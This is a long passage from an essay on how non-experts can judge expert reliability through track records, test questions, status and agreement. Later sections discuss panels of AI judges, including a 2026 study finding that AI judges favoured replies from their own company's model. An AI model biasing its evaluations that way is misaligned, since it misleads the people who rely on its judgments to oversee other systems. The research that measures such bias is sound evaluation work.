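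Suppose Petra is right on 60 percent of the yes-or-no questions in her field, and Rosa is right on 90 percent, with errors unrelated to Petra's. They will agree on 58 percent of the questions (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so if Petra marks Rosa's answers against her own, she will give Rosa 58 percent. Simon, who trained in Petra's laboratory and shares all her opinions, will get full marks from her, although he is right only 60 percent of the time. If Petra then asks Simon to mark Rosa, he will also give her 58 percent, and Petra may mistake this for independent confirmation.

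If Petra were right 90 percent of the time, she would agree with Rosa on 82 percent of questions, and anyone who shared all of Petra's opinions would deserve a high rating. So calibration works well for scientists who are already mostly right, but it helps least when scientists are often wrong and need correcting.

This habit could divide a whole field. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall model scientists who share their evidence but trust a colleague's data less the further the colleague's beliefs are from their own. Some mistrust of this kind is enough to split the simulated community into lasting camps. In a later model, from *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a report from a colleague with distant beliefs can even make a scientist less confident that the reported result occurred. O'Connor and Weatherall accept that real scientists consider much else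 when they decide what data to trust, but the models show that a community can split this way without dishonest or careless members.

### Following whoever has been right

Herrmann develops Goldman's suggestion with a model from machine learning called prediction with expert advice, in which outcomes do the work that Petra's opinions did. The novice plays a game with many rounds:

1. Each expert makes a prediction.
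2. The novice sees the experts' predictions and makes one of her own.
3. Everyone learns the outcome, and each prediction gets a penalty, called a loss, which is larger the worse the prediction was.

The novice doesn't have to pick one expert. She can average all the predictions and reduce an expert's weight as that expert's losses build up. In a common version, an expert whose losses so far add up to L has this weight:

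weight = e^(−ηL)

The number η sets how quickly the weight falls. Suppose η is 0.5 and the novice has followed two weather forecasters for ten days. Greta's losses add up to 2 and Hugo's to 5, so Greta gets 82 percent of the total weight and Hugo 18 percent. If Greta now gives an 80 percent chance of rain and Hugo gives 30 percent, the novice's forecast is 0.82 × 80 + 0.18 × 30, or 71 percent.

The novice's regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the best expert. With M experts and T rounds, and a suitable choice of η, her average regret per round is no more than a constant times:

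√(ln M / T)

This limit shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Halving it takes four times as many rounds, while going from 10 experts to 100 raises it by only about 40 percent. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if some experts are trying to mislead the novice. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can therefore eventually do almost as well as the best expert available, but will probably do badly if all the experts are bad.

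The novice has to learn the outcomes, so the method has the same limits as Goldman's reply. She also needs many questions, and everyone's predictions in advance. The questions must be clear enough that nobody can argue about the result afterwards. Herrmann's example of a disputable result is a match that an earthquake stops with five minutes left and one team far ahead. Predictions of house prices raise a further problem, because a government may act on them and change the prices.

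Whoever groups the questions can also influence the weights. Herrmann imagines a politician who favours a group of experts that predicts military events well and environmental ones badly. If she puts both subjects in one category called "security", the group's military successes will raise its weight on environmental questions.

Herrmann thinks sticking to observable events could calm political arguments somewhat. People who disagree about whether climate change is real could still agree on how to score forecasts of storms or the average global temperature.

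### Can a novice use a record at all?

Levy (2024) is much less hopeful in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, arguing that novices can't use track records, or Goldman's other kinds of evidence, to settle a real dispute unless they have expertise of their own. Climate contrarians, for example, say that scientists have manipulated the temperature record, and a novice can't tell whether this is true. This is a problem for one of Herrmann's two examples, because people can't see the Earth's average temperature the way they can see a storm hit their town. Researchers have to calculate it from many readings, so a novice who scores forecasts against it is trusting those researchers to have calculated it correctly.

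Even an ordinary repair can be hard to mark. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic probably fitted them properly, but that doesn't show that the car needed them. Comparing mechanics may not show this either, because their customers drive differently.

Predictions about public policy are even harder to mark. During the Covid-19 pandemic, economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harm lockdowns do to health, for instance by slowing the economy. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. But other research finds that total deaths tend to fall during a recession. Levy questions whether novices can mark such predictions if experts can't agree on what happened.

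Levy compares novices who try to settle these disputes with "epistemic trespassers", experts who pass judgment on fields outside their own. A virologist who assesses the economic costs of a lockdown is likely to be unreliable despite years of scientific training, and a novice is even less equipped to judge. People look at credentials, agreement and records, but on Levy's account they use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust the experts they endorse, and someone who trusts a rival institute will do the same with its experts. Both use the same criteria, so applying them more carefully wouldn't make the two agree. Levy would instead make reliable sources easier to recognise, much as trade associations and stock exchanges did when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

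This is a strong argument about long-running public disputes. But Levy is too quick to suggest that people would usually have already used any track records that could settle a dispute, because often nobody has collected them. Herrmann notes that experts still lack a system for registering predictions that policymakers could use. The Good Judgment Project built useful records by asking questions whose answers any newspaper reader could mark, such as whether the UN would recognise a state. A novice still has to trust the scorekeeper, but scoring these answers takes honesty and access to the news rather than a talent for forecasting.

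### Test questions with known answers

When nobody can mark the real question, an assessor can set other questions with known answers, as in Cooke's classical model. The assessor can then mark the answers without being an expert, but somebody has to choose questions that resemble the real one. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) proposes that the people who need the experts' advice should set the test, and that it should cover the kinds of question the experts will answer. Resistance was rare in the researchers' workshops, where only one of the 124 people refused to share their estimates.

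DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, measured how far success on one question predicts success on others. Nearly 10,000 online workers did a simple task for points under 18 different conditions, including different rates of pay, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. The researchers told 208 academics the average scores in three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. Students and online workers predicted the same 15 scores. Non-experts who came 100 points closer on one simple pay condition were, on average, 30 points closer on the rest, while academics who did so were only 9 points closer.

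The academics missed by 169 points on average, so a gain of 9 is small. But it came from a single test question, and luck affects one answer much more than the average of ten. DellaVigna and Pope also estimate that the academics differed less in skill than the non-experts did, which left less for a test to detect. Selection worked well among students. The researchers used effort, confidence and accuracy on some predictions to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the academics by 15 percent on other predictions.

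This evidence compares one checkable question with another from the same experiment. The cross-validation of Cooke's model is similarly limited to comparing test questions with each other. If an expert on ice sheets answers ten questions about recent measurements and one about the year 2100, nobody can yet check how well the first ten answers predict the accuracy of the eleventh. The assessor has to argue that all eleven draw on the same skill. That argument is more plausible for a general habit such as overconfidence than for knowledge of how a particular ice sheet melts. An expert whose ranges were much too narrow on ten questions will probably make them too narrow on the eleventh, but knowing last year's snowfall may not help an expert predict when a glacier will collapse.

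### Reputation, rank and citations

An assessor who has no record or test of an expert's performance to go on may rely on status instead. Burgman and colleagues studied this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with 123 people whose experience ranged from none to 50 years. Participants briefly described their careers, then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on questions about the subject. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed them and answered again.

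People's ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with the average ratings their colleagues gave them. In some workshops, both ratings probably reflected the same short CV rather than knowledge of who the experts were, because most of the participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. In every workshop, people with more years of experience tended to get higher ratings from their colleagues.

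The table compares colleagues' ratings with actual performance. A positive number in the last two columns means that highly rated people were more accurate.

| Workshop subject | People | Self-rating and colleagues' rating | Colleagues' rating and accuracy, before discussion | Colleagues' rating and accuracy, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.68 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
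| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.68 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that status can't identify the best judges and that only testing people can. But in groups this small, a real correlation of 0.4 could easily fail to reach significance. In most of the figures, people with higher ratings were more accurate. The average correlation across the six workshops, weighted towards the larger ones, is about 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 afterwards, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0 to 0.37. So status may help predict accuracy, but much less than the participants thought.

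Discussion was more useful. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops, and the group's average answer after discussion was usually at least as good as the highest-status person's. The exception was risk analysis, where that person did slightly better than the group.

DellaVigna and Pope found even less evidence that status predicts accuracy among academics. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and people with more citations did significantly worse. PhD students did at least as well as the academics. Having written a paper on a condition's topic made no detectable difference, and the data rule out an improvement of 8 points or more. Prominent academics didn't seem to finish the survey any faster, which counts against the explanation that they took less care because their time is valuable.

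Academics as a group came closer to the true scores than undergraduates, MBA students or online workers, but the non-experts did about as well at ranking the conditions from most to least effective. An employer choosing which incentive to try first would therefore have gained little by asking a professor instead of a non-expert.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson ranks experts by their qualifications, from a first degree, through a doctorate and active research, to major grants and awards, and recommends giving more weight to those ranked higher. The results from academics suggest that the upper levels of this ranking are little help, at least for this kind of prediction. Levy adds that both sides of a lasting dispute can usually find a highly ranked expert to support them. Campaigners who cast doubt on climate science, for example, had the support of Frederick Seitz, a former president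 of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Experts can misjudge these signs too. When DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics which groups would predict best, the academics expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate and PhD students to be less accurate, and they were wrong about both.

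## When agreement shows truth and when it shows shared error

The academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to predict best, and polling more academics would probably have given the same answer. Agreement among experts is good evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree on it if it were false, which depends on how they came to agree.

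### What a second opinion adds

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them agreeing doesn't make the guru's opinion more likely to be true. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four are uncritically repeating the same story.

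Goldman's argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the new odds on a claim as the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Write H for the claim, and X and Y for the endorsements of two experts. Then:

new odds = old odds × [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

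Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and the first expert would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. That endorsement multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability of the claim from 0.50 to 0.80. How much the second expert's endorsement adds depends only on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first expert has already endorsed the claim.

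| Second expert | Chance of endorsing the claim after the first expert does, if it is true | The same chance, if it is false | Belief after both endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| Follows the first expert 40% of the time, true or false | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Blind follower | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Goldman calls someone like the 40 percent follower a non-discriminating reflector. This person's agreement is no evidence that the first expert is right, because it is just as likely when the first expert is wrong. That is easy to miss, because the person often fails to back the first expert and so doesn't look like a disciple.

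A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Suppose three independent experts endorse a claim and ten reject it, but nine of the ten only repeat what the tenth says. If everyone who thinks independently is as reliable as the first expert, the three multiply the odds by 64 and the ten divide them by 4. The odds end up at 16 to 1 in favour of the claim, a probability of 0.94. If all ten had judged independently, the odds would have been more than 16,000 to 1 against it. Goldman, for example, wouldn't tell a novice to side with scientific creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

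Goldman describes two ways for a second expert to be at least partly independent of the first. One is to bypass the first expert, for instance by running a separate experiment. The other is to listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. Either way, the second expert might have rejected a false claim that the first accepted. Goldman thinks novices may often assume that scientists are at least partly independent in this sense, because scientists criticise each other's work.

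Agreement between experts who influence each other can be better evidence than agreement between experts who don't. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that, other things being equal, agreement is more reliable among more autonomous experts. Wright (2024) shows in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that the proof assumes both groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Experts who influence each other agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. Assuming instead that both groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim would reverse the result.

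Suppose two experts each endorse 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If they work independently, they both endorse 64 percent of true claims and 4 percent of false ones, a ratio of 16 to 1. If they discuss the evidence first, they might both endorse 76 percent of true claims and still only 4 percent of false ones. The ratio is then 19 to 1, even though neither expert is individually more accurate. But discussion might instead lead them both to endorse 64 percent of true claims and 16 percent of false ones, a ratio of 4 to 1, which is no better than hearing from one of them. We can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that they talked.

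### Followers who choose whom to follow

Goldman claims that a known follower adds no further support to an expert's view, which the philosopher David Coady calls the non-independence principle. Coady's *When experts disagree* (2007) argues that the principle is not true in general, and offers a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his main example. Someone hears a meteorologist forecast a cold day, then learns that several sensible people accept the forecast because they know the meteorologist's record. These people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters. Coady calls them meta-experts, and holds that their agreement is a reason to trust the forecast more.

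Suppose a listener thinks the meteorologist is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If the chance of a cold day was 50 percent beforehand, the meteorologist's forecast of cold raises it to 70 percent. The listener's neighbour knows nothing about the weather but looks up forecasters' records, and so repeats 90 percent of what good forecasters say and 30 percent of what guessers say. When the neighbour repeats this forecast, the chance that the meteorologist is good rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of a cold day rises to 80 percent.

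Coady is therefore right that someone who merely copies an expert can add support. But the example doesn't refute Goldman's formula. Wrong forecasts are more likely than right ones to come from guessers, whom the neighbour tends to ignore, so as far as the listener can tell, the neighbour has a 69 percent chance of repeating this forecast if it is right and a 40 percent chance if it is wrong. The last bracket is then greater than one, and the formula also gives 0.80. The example refutes only the assumption that anyone who copies is a non-discriminating reflector.

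Whether agreement counts as evidence also depends on what the observer already knows. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses a student who copies a classmate's exam answer after judging the classmate reliable. The matching answer is evidence because it reveals that judgment, so it adds nothing for an observer who already knew of it. Similarly, a listener who had already heard the neighbour praise the meteorologist would learn nothing more from hearing the neighbour repeat the forecast.

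However many neighbours check the meteorologist's record and follow the forecast, their agreement can't raise the probability of a cold day above 0.90, because even a good meteorologist is wrong one time in ten and the neighbours can't tell when. A second good meteorologist with independent evidence could raise it to nearly 0.99.

Coady applies his argument to climate change. As Alexandra (2014) explains in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, even if most climate scientists took their view from a few colleagues, their acceptance would give a layperson a strong reason to agree, because they would still be good at recognising competent work in their own field. Alexandra finds this persuasive. The argument is good if climate scientists do choose whom to believe by the quality of the work. But the guru's followers would also say that they had chosen well, and counting how many people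 agree can't distinguish the two groups.

### Agreement without contact

People can also make the same mistakes without having met. Barnett imagines a woman who sexes chickens by their head movements, while millions of others go by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the woman says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chance that it is male is only about 50 percent. This is because the millions all use the same method and so count as one opinion, even if each of them discovered it alone.

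Under Barnett's test, two people's answers are completely dependent if someone who knew one answer could have predicted the other with certainty. Applying the test requires information beyond the answers themselves, such as whether two laboratories ran separate experiments, whether two doctors looked at the same scan, or whether two AI models learned from the same text. Someone who sees only the experts' answers can count how many agree, but needs this outside information to judge how strongly their agreement supports the answer.

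### Reading the pattern of errors

Checking answers against an answer key provides some of the missing information. Suppose a forecaster rolls a die before each yes-or-no question and copies a colleague's answer unless the die lands on six, when the forecaster gives the opposite answer. If the colleague is right on five questions in six, the copier is right on 72 percent, which looks respectable. Barnett uses a similar case to show that an opinion can be usually right and not fully predictable, but still useless to someone who has heard the original.

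We can detect the copying by checking the answers against the key. An independent judge who was right 72 percent of the time would match the colleague on 72 percent of the questions the colleague got right and 28 percent of those the colleague got wrong. The copier matches the colleague on 83 percent of the questions in each group. This is the comparison in Goldman's last bracket, measured on old questions.

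Hard questions can also produce a similar pattern. Suppose two judges each get 20 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were independent and every question were equally hard, they would both be wrong on about four. If 40 of the questions were so hard that both judges tossed a coin, and the other 60 were easy, they would both be wrong on about ten, even though neither copied the other and they share no bias. But if they are both wrong on 16, difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because it can make people guess but can't make them reliably choose the wrong answer. Something else must be causing their shared errors, such as a textbook they both used, a habit they share or copying, but the scores don't show which.

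*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to ten experts in materials science and physics. The experts looked at 200 pairs of crystals and chose the crystal in each pair with the flatter electronic band. A flat band is a range of states in which the electrons' energy hardly changes, and it can be a sign of unusual magnetism or superconductivity. The researchers compared the experts' choices with a formula for flatness. If two experts each depart from the formula on 20 percent of pairs, and their departures are independent, they should disagree with each other on 32 percent.

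In 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, the two disagreed less often than they would have if each had departed from the formula independently at their own rate. Okabe and colleagues warn that this count alone proves little, because some comparisons are harder than others. They simulated experts who found the same comparisons hard but had no shared standard, and 4 to 9 percent of the simulations also produced 44 out of 45. The size of the effect is better evidence of a shared standard. After the researchers grouped the comparisons by difficulty, the experts disagreed about 7.5 percentage points less than expected. The simulated experts averaged 3.6 points, and none of the 400 simulations reached 7.5. Nearly all the experts also sided against the formula on six comparisons, while no simulation had more than four such comparisons.

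So the experts probably shared something that the formula lacks, but it may not be an error. The formula ignores a band that is flat over only a short stretch. A model that Okabe and colleagues fitted to the experts' choices counted such bands, and so picked out some known materials that the formula would have discarded. An AI model given the same images, without information about the formula, matched the experts' majority choice on 25 of the 27 comparisons where that choice differed from the formula's. When judges depart from the key in the same way, they may share an error, or the key may measure something else. The pattern doesn't show which is true unless there is a separate reason to trust the key.

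### What answers alone can rule out

Without an answer key, disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two experts give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on every question, they could both be right on all of them or wrong on all of them. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this asymmetry into a general method for working out which test results are possible, using only counts of the answers.

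Suppose a judge labels ten items, answering "a" four times and "b" six times. A result consists of three numbers: how many items really are "a", how many of those the judge labelled correctly, and how many of the real "b" items the judge labelled correctly. Before anyone sees the judge's answers, 286 combinations are possible. The answers then narrow them down:

1. The judge can't have more than four correct "a" answers or six correct "b" answers. This leaves 210 combinations.
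2. Every wrong "b" answer must be a real "a". The number of real "a" items therefore equals the correct "a" answers plus the wrong "b" answers. This leaves 35.

For example, three correct "a" answers, one correct "b" answer and seven real "a" items would pass the first step. But the judge would then have five wrong "b" answers, and adding these to the three correct "a" answers gives eight real "a" items, not seven.

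There are 35 possible pairs because anywhere from none to four of the "a" answers may be correct, which gives five possibilities, and anywhere from none to six of the "b" answers, which gives seven. Each pair determines the number of real "a" items. The method has ruled out most of the combinations, but the judge's total score could still be anything from zero to ten.

If a second judge answers "a" seven times, the two judges must disagree on at least three items and have made at least three errors between them. An assessor can use this to build an alarm that goes off when the counts prove that at least one judge has fallen below a minimum accuracy the assessor has set.

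Corrada-Emmanuel tried this on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two AI answers or call a tie. One judge was the combined vote of the benchmark's creators, and the other was GPT-4.

| Judge | Prefers answer "a" | Prefers answer "b" | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators of the benchmark | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

If the correct verdicts included eight ties, GPT-4 could have found at most three of them, so it would fail a standard that requires 50 percent correct on each kind of verdict. But the assessor doesn't know how many real ties there were and must consider all 351 possible mixes of verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that an alarm set above 46 percent would go off whatever the mix. The counts don't support a figure that low, because if the correct verdicts were 6 "a", 15 "b" and 4 ties, both judges could have been right on at least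 two-thirds of each kind.

A standard of 70 percent would set off the alarm. Both judges could meet it only if the correct verdict was "a" in at most 5 comparisons, "b" in at most 14 and a tie in at most 4, which adds up to 23 of the 25 comparisons. The alarm therefore works, but it is crude. Measured against human experts, GPT-4 was right on only about 14 percent of the ties, far below anything the counts could prove. Two judges who gave identical answers would never set off the alarm, however wrong they were, because the counts can't rule out that all their answers were correct.

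### Judges who see the world in the same way

More judges may not help if they all miss the same things. Suppose several AI reviewers screen essays and can detect only whether an essay is polished. The panel passes 90 percent of the polished essays and 10 percent of the rough ones. It is right 90 percent of the time if all the polished essays are good and all the rough ones are bad, but only 10 percent of the time if the reverse is true. The reviewers would agree equally often in both cases, because they would give the same answers.

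*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this. It assumes that the judges' answers are related to the truth only through a shared representation, meaning the information about each item that all the judges pick up. The panel's answers are then compatible with a wide range of accuracies, even with unlimited data.

In symbols, let Y be 1 if an item is good and 0 if it is not, and let A be 1 if the panel passes it and 0 if it does not. Z is the shared representation. For each value z of Z, g(z) is the chance that the panel passes an item and η(z) is the chance that the item is good. E means the average over all items. Then:

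E[min{g(Z), 1 − g(Z)}] ≤ accuracy ≤ E[max{g(Z), 1 − g(Z)}]

In the example, g is 0.9 for polished essays and 0.1 for rough ones, so the accuracy could be anything from 10 to 90 percent. If the panel always passed polished essays and never passed rough ones, the range would be 0 to 100 percent. The answers depend on g but carry no information about η, which also affects the accuracy, so they can't narrow the range.

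Chang and Zhang also show that there is a floor on the panel's error rate:

error rate ≥ E[min{η(Z), 1 − η(Z)}]

Suppose a panel reviews equal numbers of polished and rough essays, and 70 percent of the polished ones and 20 percent of the rough ones are good. If the reviewers see only polish, the best they can do is pass every polished essay and reject every rough one. They would then be wrong about 30 percent of the polished essays and 20 percent of the rough ones, or 25 percent overall. Adding a thousand more such reviewers would not reduce this error rate, but a single reviewer that could follow an argument might.

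This result limits what Dawid and Skene's method for estimating error rates can show. The method could estimate how accurately each of these reviewers detects polish, but it could not show from their answers that polish is not quality. An assessor can narrow the range to between 50 and 90 percent by assuming that the panel is right more often than not, but the answers can't justify that assumption.

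Agreement becomes more useful once a person has marked some of the answers. In an example from Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers put forward 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. On this evidence alone, the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13 to 100 percent of the acceptable papers. But the experts also know which reviewers found each paper. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer missed, the first two both found 6, and each found 30 that the other missed. The second reviewer therefore found 6 of the first reviewer's 36, or one in six. Suppose it did no better on papers that the first reviewer missed. Then the 30 it found alone are at most a sixth of the acceptable papers that the first and third both missed, so there are at least 180 such papers. In that case, all three reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable papers, and together they found at most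 120 of 270, or 44 percent.

This assumes that a paper is no less likely to appeal to one reviewer if another likes it, which may be false if the reviewers specialise in different subjects. To measure the misses without that assumption, the experts would have to read a random sample of the papers the reviewers rejected. A sample of 192 would be enough to estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95 percent confidence.

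### Panels of AI judges

Companies and researchers increasingly use AI models to judge the work of other AI models. Chang and Zhang note that models built in similar ways tend to make the same errors, so the opinions of four such models may be worth much less than four independent opinions.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four AI models reply. Judges from four companies then decided whether each reply dealt properly with the missing information, for instance by asking a question instead of giving a confident answer. Their agreement was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

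Two independent clinicians marked 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. They approved 52 and 70 percent, while the AI judges approved between 66 and 84 percent. All four AI judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, so a majority vote among them would not have removed the leniency. They differed much less from the other clinician, and overall approval rates don't show whether the judges were wrong about the same replies.

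Judges also tended to favour replies from their own company's model. For GPT-5.5, this made a difference of about 10 percentage points, enough to change which model looked most cautious. An assessor couldn't have corrected for this from the votes alone, without knowing which company had made each judge.

Some developers use agreement to shortlist AI judges before asking human experts to check them. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, they found no detectable difference between how well two locally run judges agreed with two commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other. But no dental hygiene expert had graded the coach's answers, and the researchers warn that judges with a shared bias can agree and still be wrong. One commercial judge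 also flagged facts as made up when no other judge did. It may have been mistaken or the only one to spot a real problem, and comparing it with the other judges can't show which.

### When trained experts disagree

Human experts sometimes agree too little for the question of shared error to arise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. All three used the same scoring guide, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when there is almost no consistency in how they rate the replies. Researchers usually want at least 0.40.

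The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage. Their differences were also systematic. On some aspects, one psychiatrist's ratings averaged up to 1.69 points higher than another's on a five-point scale.

Corrada-Emmanuel's logic implies that at least one of the psychiatrists must often have been wrong, but only if they were all answering the same question. When Jafari and colleagues interviewed them, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural background. People can misdescribe their own reasoning, but these accounts fit the steady differences in the ratings better than carelessness does. If the accounts are right, one psychiatrist might give a reply 5 for keeping someone talking while another gives it 2 for not sending them to a crisis line, and the average of 3.5 would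 represent neither opinion. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but a developer would still have to decide which standard the AI should meet.

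## Whether past performance carries over to new questions

Even if an assessor can check the experts' past answers and has good reason to think they judged independently, the record covers only old questions, and the person who needs advice has a new one. A good record may have come from luck, which won't help with the next question, or from skill that doesn't extend to a different kind of question.

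### Luck and short records

If 1,000 people guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right and about eleven will get nine or more. On the next ten tosses these eleven will average five, like everyone else.

Most groups also contain some skill. Suppose 900 people guess the answers to yes-or-no questions, while another 100 are right 80 percent of the time. On a test of ten questions, about 38 of the skilled people and 10 of the guessers will get at least nine right. This top group averages 9.2 on the test but will average only 7.4 on the next one, although nobody in it has got worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The test is still useful, because people picked at random would average only 5.3.

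Ranking two competent people is harder. If one judge is right 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, the worse judge will outscore the better one on about a quarter of ten-question tests. The expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 180 independent questions.

Someone who picks the best record from a large crowd also needs to see a longer record than someone who checks a person they had already chosen. One person has about a 0.1 percent chance of guessing all of ten coin tosses correctly, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people will do so is about 62 percent. With 20 tosses, the chance for the group of 1,000 drops to 0.1 percent.

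### Reshuffling the experts' answers

If the differences between experts' scores were all luck, there would be no point in giving anybody extra weight for a good score. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis, and they tested it on their 49 studies:

1. For each test question, deal out the panel's answers at random, so that every "scrambled expert" gets one.
2. Score the scrambled experts as if they were real people.
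3. Do this 1,000 times for each study.
4. See where the real panel's average score falls among the 1,000 scrambled averages.

If luck were the whole explanation, the real panel should look like a scrambled one. Its average should be above the 95th percentile of the scrambled averages in 5 percent of studies, or 2.45 of the 49. It was above that level in 20, and the probability of 20 or more by luck alone is less than one in ten trillion. The real average was also above the scrambled median in 42 studies, compared with the roughly half expected by luck.

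Reshuffling the same answers can change the average score because Cooke's calibration score, a p-value, falls very steeply as an expert gets worse. Reshuffling spreads the good answers among the experts, and ten mediocre experts who all score near zero have a lower average than one excellent expert and nine bad ones.

So some experts were better than their colleagues across a whole set of questions. Panels that answered more questions tended to show this more clearly, as expected if extra questions reduce the effect of luck. But some panels probably had no lasting differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues estimate that concluding otherwise for all 49 panels would be wrong for about 22 percent of them. The share could be a little higher, because seven panels did not score above the scrambled median. A panel with no lasting differences has an even chance of falling below that median,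 so it would take about 14 such panels to produce seven that did.

This result supports only a narrow conclusion. The score measures how well an expert's ranges fitted the outcomes, not how close the best guesses came to the truth, so a habit of giving overly narrow ranges could produce much of the difference. Related questions could also exaggerate it. In the study of political violence, an expert who happened to expect a worldwide surge in terrorism would have done well on eight questions at once. Reshuffling separates those eight successes, so the real panel looks more varied than the scrambled ones even if nobody has lasting skill. The test also compares answers within a single study of a single subject, so it can't show whether the same people would do best next year or on another subject.

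### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

In a forecasting tournament, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had tried about 15 each. The two groups' scores stayed about half a standard deviation apart on the other 174 questions, over two years. Early scores therefore helped predict later ones, but this comparison of extremes doesn't show how many of the best 100 stayed near the top.

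People who did well on questions about one region of the world also tended to do well on questions about other regions, in different answer formats, and over shorter or longer periods. A single underlying skill explained a large part of the variation in performance. This is good evidence that skill extends across topics in world politics, but much weaker evidence that it extends to forecasts for the end of the century, because the longest question stayed open for 418 days.

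In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used a later IARPA tournament to find out how long a record needs to be. They studied 326 volunteers in 2018 and 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2019. They compared each person's accuracy on the earlier and later halves of the questions. Separately, they checked how well a record or a set of psychological tests predicted accuracy on questions they had held back.

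| | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the tournament | 188 | 398 |
| Average number each person tried | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between accuracy in the two halves | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of the record with accuracy on held-back questions | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of the psychological tests alone with the same accuracy | 0.22 | 0.21 |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means that about 38 percent of the people in the top fifth on one half of the questions would also be in the top fifth on the other half. With a correlation of 0.60, about 50 percent would. By chance alone, 20 percent would. So a top forecaster's rank is fairly likely to slip, but it is still worth knowing. The paid workers' ranks were probably steadier because each of them had answered more questions.

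Himmelstein and colleagues also tracked which information helped most as questions resolved. Before any had resolved, they had only the tests and personal details such as education. Once 20 had resolved, past performance was the best guide in both seasons. Among the volunteers, however, the useful part of past performance at that stage was how many forecasts people had made, and past accuracy became more useful only after about 40 questions had resolved.

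After 80 questions, all the information together explained 57 percent of the lasting differences in later accuracy between volunteers. For the paid workers, it explained 35 percent after 80 questions and 53 percent after 200. By the 80th question, the paid workers had made an average of only 34 forecasts each, compared with 203 for the volunteers, so the number of resolved questions is a poor measure of how much is known about a particular forecaster.

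Track records also held up better than some other predictors of accuracy when the population changed. Education and open-mindedness correlated with accuracy at 0.17 and 0.20 among the volunteers, but close to zero among the paid workers. The drop doesn't prove that these traits had stopped mattering, because only 11 percent of the paid workers had a bachelor's degree and the shortened set of tests measured open-mindedness unreliably.

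### A one-hour substitute for a long record

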